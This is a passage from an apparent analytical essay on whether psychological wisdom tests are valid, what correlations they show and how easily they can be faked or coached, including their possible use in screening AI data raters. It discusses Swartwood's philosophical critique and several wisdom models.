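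The choice of test can also affect how groups compare. Treichler, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Women and Men Differ in Relative Strengths in Wisdom Profiles*, studied 659 adults in San Diego who took both the SD-WISE and the full version of Ardelt's scale. Women averaged higher than men on Ardelt's scale, 3.69 against 3.56, while both groups averaged 3.86 on the SD-WISE. Men scored higher on the SD-WISE's decisiveness and emotional regulation parts, and women scored higher on the other four, so the differences cancelled out in the overall score. Ardelt's scale has no separate part for decisiveness.

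Even two wisdom questionnaires can agree poorly. *The Wisdom Acquired During Emergencies Scale* presents a newer questionnaire that correlated at only 0.22 with the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale (BWSS). The newer questionnaire correlated more strongly with empathic concern (0.40), conscientiousness (0.33) and satisfaction with life (0.29).

Dong and colleagues put the usual correlation between wisdom tests at 0.20 to 0.40, but their own meta-analysis pools results from many studies on how wisdom tests relate to other qualities, not to one another. It includes the SWIS but not the SD-WISE. The table gives some of the average correlations for self-report scales and performance measures.

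| Quality | Self-report scales | Performance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Neuroticism | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Personal growth and purpose | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Intelligence | 0.03 | 0.15 |

People who score high on the questionnaires tend to describe themselves as happy, sociable, confident and calm. People who score high on performance measures are slightly more intelligent than average and interested in personal growth, but have no other distinctive personality traits. The SWIS is a questionnaire, but its results fall between these two patterns. It did not correlate with self-esteem or conscientiousness and correlated modestly with extraversion (0.21), perhaps because it asks about one event instead of a person's whole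 character.

Dong and colleagues argue that the two kinds of test capture different aspects of the same phenomenon. They suggest that questionnaires measure how wise people feel in everyday life, while performance measures capture how wise they can be when they try, as judged by somebody else. The main evidence for a single phenomenon is that both kinds correlate with well-being, personal growth and openness to new ideas. This is weak evidence, because two tests can both correlate with a third trait while barely correlating with each other. The average correlation with openness was 0.34 for questionnaires and 0.18 for performance measures. If openness were all they had in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.34 × 0.18, or about 0.06.

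Narcissism should be a good check on both kinds of test, since a grandiose, entitled person is close to the opposite of a wise one. The meta-analysis found no reliable correlation in either direction. The average correlation was 0.19 for questionnaires, which would mean that narcissists score slightly higher, and −0.11 for performance measures, but with only four samples, either figure could be due to chance. Dong and colleagues suggest that narcissists may admit to lacking compassion but overrate their abilities, and that these tendencies offset each other on a questionnaire.

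### How wisdom nominees score

Wisdom nominees did better than the control group on all four tests in the Austrian study. Because the nominees were also better educated and had larger vocabularies, the researchers repeated the comparison with both held constant. The fourth column shows the share of the variation in scores that group membership explained after this adjustment. The last column is an estimate from the averages, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

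| Test | Nominees' average | Controls' average | Variation explained | Chance that a random nominee outscores a random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAWS (1–6) | 4.62 | 4.27 | 8.2% | 69% |
| ASTI (1–4) | 3.35 | 3.07 | 13.5% | 73% |
| 3D-WS (1–5) | 3.82 | 3.60 | 5.9% | 65% |
| BWP (1–7) | 3.17 | 2.62 | 4.6% | 65% |

These differences are real but small. In the last column, the best test is right about three times in four, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

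Before any adjustment, the BWP separated the groups about as well as Ardelt's scale did. It looks worst after the researchers adjusted for education and vocabulary, when the difference between the groups became only marginally significant (*p* = 0.057). A test that requires people to talk at length may well favour the articulate. But the BWP comparison also involved just over half as many people as the others, which makes any difference harder to establish.

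The grades for the two interviews are another outside sign, and they gave similar results. Grades for the first interview, about a difficult event, correlated at 0.32 with the ASTI and 0.26 with the SAWS. Grades for the second, about a conflict, correlated at 0.26 with Ardelt's scale and 0.22 with the BWP. Glück and colleagues had predicted that questionnaires about oneself would correlate with the first interview and tests with more about other people would correlate with the second. The results fit that prediction, but with 94 people a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so a test could easily reach significance for one interview and miss it for the other by chance.

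### What is wrong with nomination

The weak results could come from flaws in the tests or in the nominations. Some nominators knew their nominee well, and others hardly at all. Glück found that people may nominate someone they barely know who once told them something that changed their life for the better. The remark may have been wise, or the person may say similar things to everyone and have happened to say this one at the right moment.

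Nomination also misses people. A wise woman whose friends don't listen to the radio won't be nominated, and 35 of the 82 nominees declined to take part, some perhaps because they were too modest to accept the description. The control group may also have been unusually wise, because people who volunteer for hours of interviews about painful experiences are probably more interested in such matters than most. Yet the researchers had the impression that few people in either group showed impressive wisdom.

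Most of these faults would make a good test look worse than it is. For example, if half of the nominees were wise and the other half were no different from the controls, the wise half would have to average 0.44 points above the controls on Ardelt's scale to produce the reported difference of 0.22 points.

Other faults could make a test look better. If people nominate those who speak well or seem serene, a test of eloquence or serenity will pick out nominees. Nominees who knew somebody had called them wise may also have rated themselves more generously on the questionnaires, though this probably didn't improve their answers to the Berlin problem.

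Asking several people about each person would be an improvement. Glück proposes asking friends, colleagues and family, and suspects that few people would seem wise to all of them. An employer could do something similar with references, but applicants would choose referees who admire them. She also mentions judging people by whether they live good lives, as philosophers suggest, or by whether they give good advice to many kinds of people. Giving advice is closer to what raters do, but somebody would still have to decide which advice was good.

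### Whether the tests measure parts of one thing

Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, explain the low correlations through the Indian story in which blind men each touch a different part of an elephant and describe different animals. They think some tests measure the "head" of wisdom, such as knowledge and reasoning, while others measure its "heart", such as compassion and openness. People need both to act wisely in a real crisis, because those who reason well in a laboratory may not think clearly when they are upset, and kind, calm people may not know what to do.

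On this view, the tests don't need to correlate highly, just as strength and balance can both matter in gymnastics without being highly correlated. The nominee results fit this idea reasonably well, because Ardelt's scale and the BWP each pick up something the other misses. By the standard formula for combining two predictors, they would together explain about 10% of the variation in who was a nominee, compared with about 6% for either alone.

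The idea that each test measures a different part of wisdom is compatible with almost any result. A test of fluency and a test of good humor, neither of which measures wisdom, could have a low correlation with each other and still explain more of who gets nominated as wise together than either does alone. Better evidence would be that people who score high on both kinds of test handle real crises better than people who score high on only one. Glück and Weststrate acknowledge that there is no outside criterion for who is wise, which makes it hard to determine which test is best.

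If they are right, a company that used a single test would hire many people with only half of what it wanted. To avoid this, it would have to set a cut-off on both kinds of test, which would leave about 61 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example.

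## Can wisdom be measured without a standard of right decisions?

In *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), the philosopher Jason Swartwood argues that nobody can be confident that a test measures wisdom without some way of telling good decisions from bad ones, and that no wisdom test has one. He uses "wisdom" to mean practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Aristotle's Greek), the understanding that enables a person to make reliably good decisions about how to live.

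### Swartwood's argument

Swartwood starts with chess, where tournament results show who plays well, so researchers can check any supposed sign of skill against them. Choosing the best move in a given position is a good sign. Remembering positions is a much weaker sign, and in early studies experts did not think further ahead than novices. Without tournament results, all three abilities would have looked like sensible measures of chess skill.

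Success is harder to define in teaching, but researchers can at least measure how much students learn. The Measures of Effective Teaching study followed more than 3,000 teachers in seven US school districts and randomly assigned students to them. A measure that combined students' past test results with classroom observations, student feedback and other information predicted how well a teacher's new students would do. Trained observers also rated videos of lessons on general "best practices" such as engaging students, managing time and giving good feedback. According to Swartwood, these ratings alone did not significantly predict what students learned. One explanation is that the same critical remark may motivate one student and demoralize another, so an observer with a checklist can't tell whether feedback is good for the student who receives it.

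Swartwood then invents a game called Mess, which uses the board and pieces of chess but has no checkmate. The player whose moves form the more coherent and beautiful strategy wins. Everyone agrees that some strategies are better than others, but they disagree widely about which. Someone might propose to measure skill at Mess by years of play or by the ability to state general principles, but there would be no way to check whether either correlated with winning, because no one could establish who had won.

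He thinks wisdom tests are in the same position, for the following reasons:

1. We can be confident that a test measures a high-level achievement, or a component of one, only if it has a clear and representative standard of success.
2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement.
3. Success in it means grasping what one ought to do, all things considered, in particular situations.
4. A test of practical wisdom therefore needs a clear and representative standard for such decisions.
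5. Existing wisdom tests have no such standard.

It follows that we can't be confident that they measure practical wisdom.

"All things considered" means that a wise person must weigh goals as well as pursue them. Suppose your spouse has secretly paid someone to raise your child's score on a college admissions test. A lawyer can tell you how to stay out of trouble, but you still have to decide how much staying out of trouble matters compared with loyalty, fairness and your child's future. "Representative" rules out tests that are too easy. Knowing that one shouldn't scream at a partner for raising a reasonable concern is no evidence of wisdom, just as a weather forecaster's nearly perfect record of predicting no rain in a desert is no evidence of skill.

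Swartwood accepts that the tests probably measure things that wise people need, such as concern for others and awareness of one's own ignorance. He compares these to knowing how a pawn moves, which every chess player knows, good or bad.

His conclusion is about confidence, so high scorers may still make better decisions. The comparison with teaching can't settle whether they do, because general habits of thought might matter more in moral life than in a classroom. But the comparison does put the burden of proof on the people who use the tests.

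### Two careful people who disagree

In one of Swartwood's cases, Xiong helps care for a relative who has schizophrenia and is terrified of being manipulated. The relative refuses his antipsychotic drug, which seems to make him unpleasantly drowsy, and gets worse without it. He takes it more willingly when Xiong tells him it is Tylenol, a common painkiller. Xiong has to decide whether to keep lying.

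Imagine two people, Ana and Ben, who consider this carefully. Both admit they don't know how the drug feels to him. They picture his fear when he goes without it and his sense of betrayal if he finds out, and they would ask his doctor about a less sedating drug. But Ana thinks Xiong should keep lying until the new prescription arrives, because the man's hallucinations are driving away his few friends. Ben thinks Xiong should stop tonight, because the lie is the kind of manipulation the man fears.

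Ana and Ben would get much the same grades in the Berlin wisdom paradigm, because scorers ignore the decision itself. Swartwood cites a published high-scoring answer about a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry, in which the speaker notes that she may be terminally ill or live in another culture. He thinks a clever undergraduate who had worked hard in an anthropology class could give that answer without having any idea what the girl should do.

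Ardelt's scale has no item like Xiong's problem. Ana and Ben could both reject "Ignorance is bliss" and report compassion for everyone, yet their compassion leads them to opposite decisions. A doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient distress may also be compassionate.

Swartwood doesn't discuss the San Diego scale, but his argument applies to it at least as well. Ana and Ben both decide quickly and give advice willingly, so both would earn points for decisiveness and social advising, even if one of them is badly wrong.

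They could also give identical answers on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale if each had faced Xiong's problem in their own family, because both would have considered the relative's point of view, doubted their own opinion and looked for a compromise. Grossmann and his colleagues accept this. In a 2018 review that Swartwood quotes, they wrote that the principles of wise reasoning do not necessarily suggest "a single solution or desired outcome".

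Equal scores might be fair here. Swartwood allows that a hard situation can have more than one good answer, and this may be such a situation. His point is clearer when one of the verdicts is plainly wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn considers whether to turn in his companion Jim, who is escaping from slavery. If Huck listened to everyone, doubted himself and concluded that Jim was somebody's property, he could score as high as if he had helped Jim get away.

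Ana and Ben would both pass a company's wisdom screen and then give the same chatbot answer opposite labels. The company could not use their scores to choose between the labels.

### Objections and answers

Judith Glück raised the possible objection that psychologists measure intelligence even though they disagree about what it is. Swartwood answers that, despite this disagreement, researchers can pick one definition of intelligence and set tasks on which success is clear by that definition. They can't do the same for practical wisdom until they can say which decisions are good.

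Swartwood argues that surveys can't supply the standard by recording what a culture considers wise, because many cultures have endorsed slavery and that did not make it wise. In a later textbook chapter, *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom* (2022), he points out that a psychologist can describe introverts without saying that anyone ought to be one. But calling someone wise implies that others should aspire to be like them, and no survey of what people think can establish that. Such surveys also rarely include questions about what someone should do in a specific case like Xiong's.

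A more technical objection is that researchers have a way to measure expertise where no correct answers exist. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio compares how much a person's judgments vary between cases with how much they vary when the same case is repeated. Suppose someone rates the harm in each of a set of messages from 1 to 5, then rates the same messages again. If the ratings have a variance of 2 between messages and 0.2 between the two ratings of the same message, the ratio is 10, which suggests that the person notices differences and judges consistently. A company could easily calculate this for its raters.

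Swartwood replies that a chess player can apply subtle rules with perfect consistency and still lose every game. Ethics poses a further difficulty, because someone has to decide which cases are alike before calling a person inconsistent. A rater who always marks insults against compatriots as harmful and insults against foreigners as harmless would have an excellent ratio.

Swartwood also denies that he is asking for too much precision. He accepts that a test of wisdom could be good even if it couldn't rank the wisest 1% of people. But he argues there is no assurance that existing tests separate people with a lot of practical wisdom from people with little.

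He doubts that better methods will help. Following the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, he holds that practical wisdom is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules would tell an unwise person what to do in every situation. He would rather have philosophers and psychologists study wisdom without trying to measure it. He notes that evolutionary theory explains how the platypus arose but could not have predicted it, and that this doesn't make it a worse theory.

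This is the least convincing part of his case. If wisdom can't be codified, scorers can't use a simple answer key, but a panel of good judges could still assess decisions one at a time. The harder problem is choosing the panel. Researchers know which chess moves are best because they study players who win, but moral judgment has no contests that show who is best at it. Glück similarly writes in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (2020) that "we would need a lot of wisdom ourselves" to recognise a wise solution to a truly complex problem.

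Swartwood's earlier paper, *Wisdom as an expert skill* (2013), also gives some grounds for optimism. It argues that wisdom is the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in fields such as firefighting, and that real people can develop it. Firefighters improve partly because they see whether the fire goes out. If people become wiser in a similar way, they must get some feedback on their decisions, however late and unclear, and researchers might be able to use it too.

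### What the tests could still be good for

Psychologists can reply that a way of reasoning has value even when people can't agree on the right decision. For example, we assess a trial partly by whether the judge heard both sides, which we can check without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. *Navigating the Unknown*, by Grossmann and Weststrate, describes a similar shift in wisdom research, from studying rare exemplars and desired outcomes to specifying the processes that support sound judgment under uncertainty.

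The word "sound" raises Swartwood's question again, because someone still has to say which judgments are sound. The preprint of *Navigating the unknown* links these processes to cooperation, better relationships and less polarization. Researchers can observe these outcomes, which are usually good. But people also cooperate in doing wrong, and a peaceful compromise can leave an injustice in place.

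*Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) extends the process view to AI. It proposes training AI systems in wise reasoning instead of aligning them with specific human values, an approach it considers full of difficulties. Such a system might handle disagreement better than one that applies a fixed list of values, but it would still have to give Xiong an answer.

The process view is less useful for a wisdom screen than for psychology. A fair hearing has value for the people involved, but if Ana and Ben each record only "harmful" or "harmless", the care they took helps the data only if it improved their verdicts. A company that valued their reasoning would have to collect it.

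A second reply is that prerequisites are worth measuring. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are wise and that all 100 have the humility and interest in other perspectives that wisdom requires. If half of the other 900 also have these qualities, admitting only people who have them raises the share of wise people from 10% to 18% (100 of 550). If nine in ten of the others have them, the share rises only to 11% (100 of 910). Swartwood's comparison with the rules of chess suggests something closer to the second case. But most people score low on the Berlin test, which suggests that its criteria, at least, are harder to meet.

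Real tests would also turn some wise people away. At the pass rates estimated earlier for nominees and the public, a cut-off of 3.82 on Ardelt's scale would raise the share of wise people among those accepted to about 16%, but it would reject half of the wise applicants. And if the tests measure only prerequisites for wisdom, as a quiz on how the pieces move measures only a prerequisite for playing chess well, a company has reason to set a low minimum score but no reason to prefer the highest scorers.

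The third reply offers a partial standard for the decisions themselves. The psychologist Robert Sternberg has long defined wisdom as balancing one's own interests with those of other people and the wider world to achieve a common good. Scorers could check whether a decision does this without first settling every moral question. For example, they could mark down someone who would drug Xiong's relative just to have a quiet evening.

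But while a standard of balance can rule out selfish decisions, it can't identify the right one among several considerate ones. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, point out that people can balance interests through a sense of justice, group loyalty, legal rights or simple bargaining, with very different results. Dawn and her brothers, for example, could split the cost of their parents' headstone equally, pay in proportion to their incomes, or have Dawn cover whatever her choice added to the price. Each solution takes everyone's interests into account, and so do Ana and Ben. In Huck's case, balance could even mislead, because a compromise between Jim and the person who claims to own him gives weight to a claim that deserves none.

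### The common wisdom model

Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to resolve their disputes about what wisdom is. Grossmann, Weststrate and eight colleagues, including Ardelt and Brienza, presented the resulting common wisdom model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). The model has two components. *Perspectival metacognition* means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, much as in wise reasoning. *Moral aspirations* include balancing one's own interests with other people's and feeling part of a shared humanity.

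The second component would exclude a clever villain who considers every perspective in order to exploit people. It doesn't fully answer Swartwood, though, because people can aspire to do right without knowing what is right. Ana and Ben have the same aspirations, and a Huck who sincerely believed that returning Jim was his duty might share them.

The journal published nine commentaries alongside the model, and several critics thought it left out something essential. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, found its definition of moral aspirations vague. Aldwin, Igarashi and Levenson (2020), in *Only Half the Story*, welcomed the emphasis on morality but objected that the model neglected self-transcendence, which they regard as the heart of moral development. They also argued that what people in a laboratory say they would do has little or no relationship to how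 they behave. If so, even a test that graded decisions correctly might not identify people who act wisely. As with Ardelt's similar criticism of the Berlin test, this matters less for choosing raters.

Glück found the model convincing as an account of wise reasoning but doubted that it covered wise behaviour, which also requires people to manage strong emotions. She proposed four ways to check any model of wisdom: compare it with ordinary people's views, compare it with experts' views, test its predictions, and use philosophers' thought experiments. The first two show what people believe about wisdom, which Swartwood would not accept as a standard. Glück calls the third partly circular, because researchers' predictions depend on their theories. One plausible prediction is that a small group of people become wisest in early old age while most people don't change. She had yet to see a measure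 that produced this pattern. Thought experiments can show that a quality is not enough for wisdom, as Huck's case does for open-mindedness, but they can't validate anyone's score.

*A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (2020), a reply by four of the model's developers, defends the need for a shared definition and tries to clarify the role of morality. Disagreement continued, even among the model's developers. Kristjánsson and colleagues report that Ardelt wanted a larger place for compassionate love, Brienza doubted that wisdom requires moral grounding even in theory, and Grossmann acknowledged that the moral component remained underspecified.

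Kristjánsson and colleagues think the model is too cautious about morality. Their model of phronesis includes a "blueprint", an overall understanding of what makes a life go well, and they openly endorse moral realism, the view that moral claims can be objectively true. This meets Swartwood's demand in principle but not in practice, because even if there is a fact about whether Xiong should lie, scorers would still have to know what it is.

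Researchers at the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues in Birmingham, where Kristjánsson works, have nevertheless built tests of phronesis. One measure assesses how well people's justifications match the actions they choose in moral dilemmas (Jubilee Centre, 2023). This comes closer to grading decisions than the four established tests do, but Ana and Ben could both do well on it, since each has a good reason for their choice. The report calls for more research on whether the measure is reliable and valid and whether it predicts moral behaviour.

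The centre's first full test took more than 45 minutes and was complicated to score, so the researchers replaced it with a shorter one. The centre says on its page about the *New Short Phronesis Measure* that phronesis can be measured, and reports that high scores are associated with flourishing and moral engagement. For Swartwood, this association would be enough only if people who flourish and care about morality also reliably decide well. Stichter (2023), another philosopher of virtue, gives a reason to doubt that they do: a person can reliably live by their own idea of a good life even when that idea is mistaken.

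## Can the tests be faked or coached?

Even a test that measured wisdom well among volunteers could fail in hiring, because applicants have much more reason to want a high score. For example, Ardelt's scale includes a statement about always trying to look at all sides of a problem. One applicant may answer "definitely true" because they sincerely but wrongly believe it. Another may give the same answer knowing it is false. A third may have taken a course that taught them both what to answer and how to consider other people's views, so their answer is now partly true.

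Psychologists use the term "social desirability bias" for both sincere self-deception and deliberate impression management. Faking is impression management for a purpose, such as getting a job. Coaching is harder to classify because it can raise a person's score with or without improving the underlying ability.

### How much volunteers flatter themselves

Ardelt found no relationship between her scale and social desirability, but Taylor, Bates and Webster (2011) did, in an online survey of 176 mostly Australian adults. According to Glück and colleagues, scores on Ardelt's scale in that survey correlated at 0.20 with self-deception and 0.24 with impression management. Both correlations are small. If a company hired the top fifth of scorers on Ardelt's scale from such a group, and scores on both measures followed bell curves, the hires' average impression management score would be only about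 a third of a standard deviation above the group's.

The same survey seems to have produced conflicting results for the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS). According to the abstract, social desirability contaminated Ardelt's scale but not the SAWS. Yet Glück and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.26 between the SAWS and self-deception, which is higher than the figure for Ardelt's scale and, with 176 people, very unlikely to be due to chance. The abstract's claim may be about impression management, for which Glück and colleagues give a figure only for Ardelt's scale. If so, SAWS scores were affected by sincere exaggeration but not by deliberate exaggeration. Webster, one of the researchers, also created the SAWS, which is a reason to treat the abstract's claim with some caution.

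A meta-analysis covering ten samples fits this explanation fairly well. Ardelt's scale correlated at 0.28 with self-deception and 0.26 with impression management. The corresponding figures were 0.17 and 0.05 for the SAWS and −0.03 and 0.04 for the SWIS, and none of these four differed reliably from zero. So the bias in Ardelt's scale is probably real, even though she worded most of its statements negatively to prevent it.

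Spoken answers may be less affected, but the evidence is limited. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* recorded 30 students at a Chinese university giving advice to a laptop camera, which they were asked to imagine was a friend or teacher in trouble. Scorers graded the recordings on the Berlin criteria and a set of Chinese criteria. Neither set of grades correlated significantly with the students' scores on a questionnaire that detects implausibly virtuous answers. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, Ardelt's scale had correlated with that kind of score at 0.26.

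However, one of the correlations in the camera study was calculated from only 23 students. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.26 would fail to reach significance about three times in four. The researchers also point out that the students knew someone might evaluate what they said.

It isn't clear what the bias questionnaires measure. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2022), in *A meta‐analytic test of the validity of social desirability scales*, pooled 41 results from 8,980 people who had filled in such a questionnaire and played economic games that show how well people treat other players. High scorers should have treated others worse than low scorers did if they were only pretending to be good, and better if they really were good. The correlation between people's scores and how well they treated others was close to zero, and the researchers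 advised scholars and practitioners to stop using these questionnaires.

In other research, people who knew high scorers on impression management confirmed that those scorers had good self-control. So some people who say they never cover up their mistakes may be telling the truth, or close to it, and a company that deducted points for such answers would penalize them for being honest.

### What changes when a job is at stake

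All these correlations come from people who had little to gain by exaggerating. They show whether people who habitually present themselves well also tend to get high wisdom scores, but a company needs to know how far an applicant can raise a score by trying. If every volunteer answered a questionnaire honestly, its correlation with impression management would be zero, but an applicant could still pick the best answer to every statement. The SWIS is close to this case, since its correlations are near zero and anyone who marks 5 throughout gets a perfect score.

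A simple instruction can change answers a great deal. The Australian survey used a bias questionnaire called the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. One part of it has statements such as "I never get jealous over the good fortune of others" and a maximum score of 20. The norms for that part come from 433 Canadian students.

| Instruction | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Respond honestly | 4.9 | 6.9 |
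| Play up your good points | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The men's average was about one standard deviation higher when they were told to show off than when they were told to answer honestly, while the women's was only about a quarter of one higher. Women therefore scored higher than men when answering honestly but lower when showing off. A company could correct for exaggeration by raising its cut-off if everyone exaggerated equally, but these two groups did not.

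The most detailed recent study of how people fake also did not use a wisdom test. *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales* (Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler, 2025) reanalysed two experiments with 305 and 251 participants. People first took a personality questionnaire normally. The researchers then asked some of them to imagine applying for a job and to fake a high or a low score, after explaining the trait and giving examples of how high and low scorers describe themselves. Afterwards the participants wrote down exactly what they had done.

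The researchers identified 22 general faking behaviours and 13 more specific ones in 533 of these accounts. Some people played the role of a suitable person, for example, and some took steps to avoid detection. Many combined several methods. This variety helps explain why faking is hard to detect, since a check for one method, such as giving a string of extreme answers, will miss people who use another.

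One of the two traits in these experiments was need for cognition, which means enjoying hard thinking. The cognitive part of Ardelt's scale covers nearly the same thing, so the result probably applies to it too. An applicant who wants to look thoughtful can easily reject a statement about avoiding situations that require deep thought. Röhner and colleagues consider self-report questionnaires with graded answers especially easy to fake, because people can usually tell what the questionnaire is for. Ardelt's scale, the San Diego scale, the SAWS and the SWIS all use graded answers.

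The damage depends on how many people fake and by how much. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants raise their scores on Ardelt's scale by one standard deviation and the other 700 answer honestly. A standard deviation was 0.39 points in the Austrian control group, so each faker needs to move only about 15 of the 39 answers by one step. If the company hires the top 200 and the two groups are otherwise alike, about 123 of those hired will be fakers, which is more than 60%, although fakers make up only 30% of the applicants. About 63 honest applicants who would have been hired if nobody had faked lose their places.

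Fakers also need to know which answers score well. Röhner and colleagues cite research in which people faking a job questionnaire pictured a stereotypical good worker. Such a worker is presumably calm, helpful and decisive, and very similar traits raise scores on the SD-WISE. A good worker may also seem sure of their opinions, which would lower their score on the SWIS, where high scorers report having doubted their own view. An applicant who fakes without reading up on wisdom might therefore gain most on the SD-WISE. This is a guess from the wording of the statements, but a company could test it cheaply by asking some existing staff to answer each questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if they badly wanted the job.

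### Asking people to be wise

To raise their score on the Berlin wisdom paradigm, people have to produce a better answer rather than tick a different box, and wanting to is not always enough. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Using the Concept of Wisdom to Enhance the Expression of Wisdom Knowledge* describes a study by Glück and Baltes (2006) that tested whether people do better when told to "try to give a wise response". The 318 participants came from three age groups. In three conditions, the instructions brought the idea of wisdom to mind to different degrees. Other participants received instructions about intelligence or served as a control group.

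Telling people to be wise had no effect on their scores overall. It raised the scores of people who already had many of the resources that wisdom draws on, such as intelligence, openness and rich life experience, and lowered the scores of people who had few of them. The study had at least five conditions, with no more than 64 people in each on average, and fewer once the researchers took resources into account. The pattern would be more convincing if another large study found it too.

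Trying to sound wise could plausibly lower a person's score, though. Someone with little to say about a problem may resort to stock phrases and tell Joyce that everything happens for a reason and she should follow her heart. A scorer using the Berlin criteria would find that this answer offers no options, ignores Joyce's circumstances and expresses no doubt. The same person might have done better by describing what happened when their own aunt moved in with the family.

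The Berlin group avoided this problem by not telling people that the test was about wisdom. A company could hardly keep that secret for long, because applicants talk to one another. Once applicants knew, the gap in scores between people with many resources and people with few would probably widen. A company might welcome a wider gap, but part of the increase would come from intelligence, which it could measure more cheaply with an intelligence test. It would also have to collect its own norms, because published averages come from people who did not know what the test was for.

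Some people guess what scorers want without any coaching, as the man whose wise-sounding answers did not convince Glück apparently did. Glück warns that highly intelligent people may be able to fake wisdom in what they say. Most of them don't seem to do so spontaneously, since BWP scores correlate with intelligence at only about 0.22 across studies. But that figure comes from uncoached people, and the correlation could be considerably higher among applicants if clever ones also learn the scoring rules faster.

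### Once the criteria are public

The scoring rules are not hard to learn. The manual contains sample answers at several levels, and Glück and colleagues printed a model quotation for each of the five criteria in a freely available article. To show uncertainty, for instance, their model speaker admits to having talked a great deal without knowing how any of it would work out in reality. An applicant could prepare one sentence for each criterion and adapt them all to whatever problem came up. Here is an invented answer of this kind to the problem about people who realise they have not achieved what they planned:

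> It depends on the person. At thirty they could still retrain, but at eighty they might do better to think about what they did achieve. Some people care most about a career and others about their family, so I wouldn't tell them which goal matters. They could talk to friends, choose a smaller goal and see how they feel in a year, because nobody knows in advance how it will turn out.

Scorers might give this answer 2 for factual knowledge, 3 for procedural knowledge, 4 for lifespan contextualism, 3 for value relativism and 4 for uncertainty. The average, 3.2, would be higher than the scores of about seven in ten people in the Austrian comparison group and about the same as the average wisdom nominee's (3.17). The applicant could say all of this without any particular insight into disappointment. With a few changes, the same sentences would fit Joyce's case: at 60 she may not get another chance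 to run a business, some grandmothers would want to live with the children and others wouldn't, and she could try one arrangement and review it in six months.

A memorised outline doesn't provide the depth needed for a top grade in factual knowledge. An applicant who has one sentence ready about age will struggle to explain why a failed career feels different at 50 than at 30. The Berlin group's own standard for a wise answer would therefore be fairly safe from coaching. But almost nobody meets that standard, so a company would have to set its cut-off around 3 or 4, where a prepared outline helps most.

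Scorers could learn to distrust stock phrases such as "it depends on the person", but honest applicants use them too. Changing the problem stops applicants from memorising whole answers, but scorers then need more training, and a memorised outline is still just as useful. A company can no longer keep the criteria secret. It could write new ones, but it would then have to show from scratch that they were related to wisdom.

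### Exercises that raise scores

People can also get higher scores without knowing the criteria. The largest gain of known size, almost a standard deviation, came in the Berlin group's experiment on talking a problem over before answering. Evidence-Based Wisdom names two related exercises that improved answers in other studies. In one, people imagine travelling the world on a cloud, which presumably reminds them how differently other people live. In the other, they hold a dialogue with themselves.

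Another method is to think about a problem as an outsider would. Glück reports that people reason significantly more wisely when they view a problem in the third person instead of the first, even if they change only how they think about it. The month of third-person diary writing mentioned earlier uses the same idea, but people practise it as a habit instead of following an instruction once.

These exercises would affect the four tests differently. An applicant could do any of the exercises just before a Berlin interview, though self-distancing would probably help less there than in a quarrel of their own, because the people in Berlin problems are already strangers. On the SWIS, an applicant reports how they reasoned in a past conflict, so an exercise could change only how they remember that reasoning. Someone who has just spent ten minutes picturing an argument from a colleague's side may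 sincerely report having done so at the time.

### When a gain counts as learning

Glück and Baltes distinguished short-term interventions, which give people better access to what they already know, from learning through life experience and from teaching people the skills that make up wisdom. Someone who scores higher after talking a problem over has probably not become wiser, but the higher score isn't false, since they gave a better answer.

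A test that allows conversation gives a fair picture of how raters will work if they discuss hard cases with a colleague, but it will overrate them if they label alone, at one case every few minutes. A company that thinks one of these exercises works could also make it part of the job. For example, it could ask raters to imagine how people in another country would see an answer before they label it. This would take a few seconds per case and help everyone, including raters who had never practised for the test.

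A gain counts as learning if it lasts and carries over to problems unlike those in the training. To check this, a company could coach a randomly chosen half of a group on Berlin problems. A month later, it would test everyone, without reminders, on new Berlin problems and on letters like the one about Dawn's headstone. If the coached half is 0.8 standard deviations ahead on the Berlin problems but only 0.2 ahead on the letters, about a quarter of the gain has carried over, and the rest is probably skill at the Berlin test. If the coached half is 0.8 ahead on the Berlin problems and 0.7 ahead on the letters, the coaching has taught people something more general.

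A well-rehearsed outline could still get past this check, because scorers reward much the same things in both tests, such as admitting ignorance and considering other people's views. A better check would include a task where nobody has told the participants what counts, and would look at what they do as well as what they say. For example, researchers could leave an important fact out of a case and see who asks for it, since someone coached only to say "I'd need to know more" may never ask.

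Preparing for a test can turn into learning. Someone who memorises "How old is this person, and what do they care about?" to get through an interview may go on asking it for years, and it would be odd to call that cheating. Studying for a driving test also raises the score, and examiners welcome it because learners need the rules on the road. The Berlin criteria have less support than those rules. As Swartwood's argument suggests, nobody has shown that people who start meeting the criteria also start making better decisions.

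### Answers written by a language model

Applicants who take the test at home no longer need to learn the five criteria. They can paste them into a chatbot along with the problem and, within seconds, get a fluent answer that addresses all five. The chatbot can also supply the depth that a memorised outline lacks, so it may raise scores further than coaching can. In a video interview, an applicant could read the answer from a second window, pausing occasionally to sound spontaneous.

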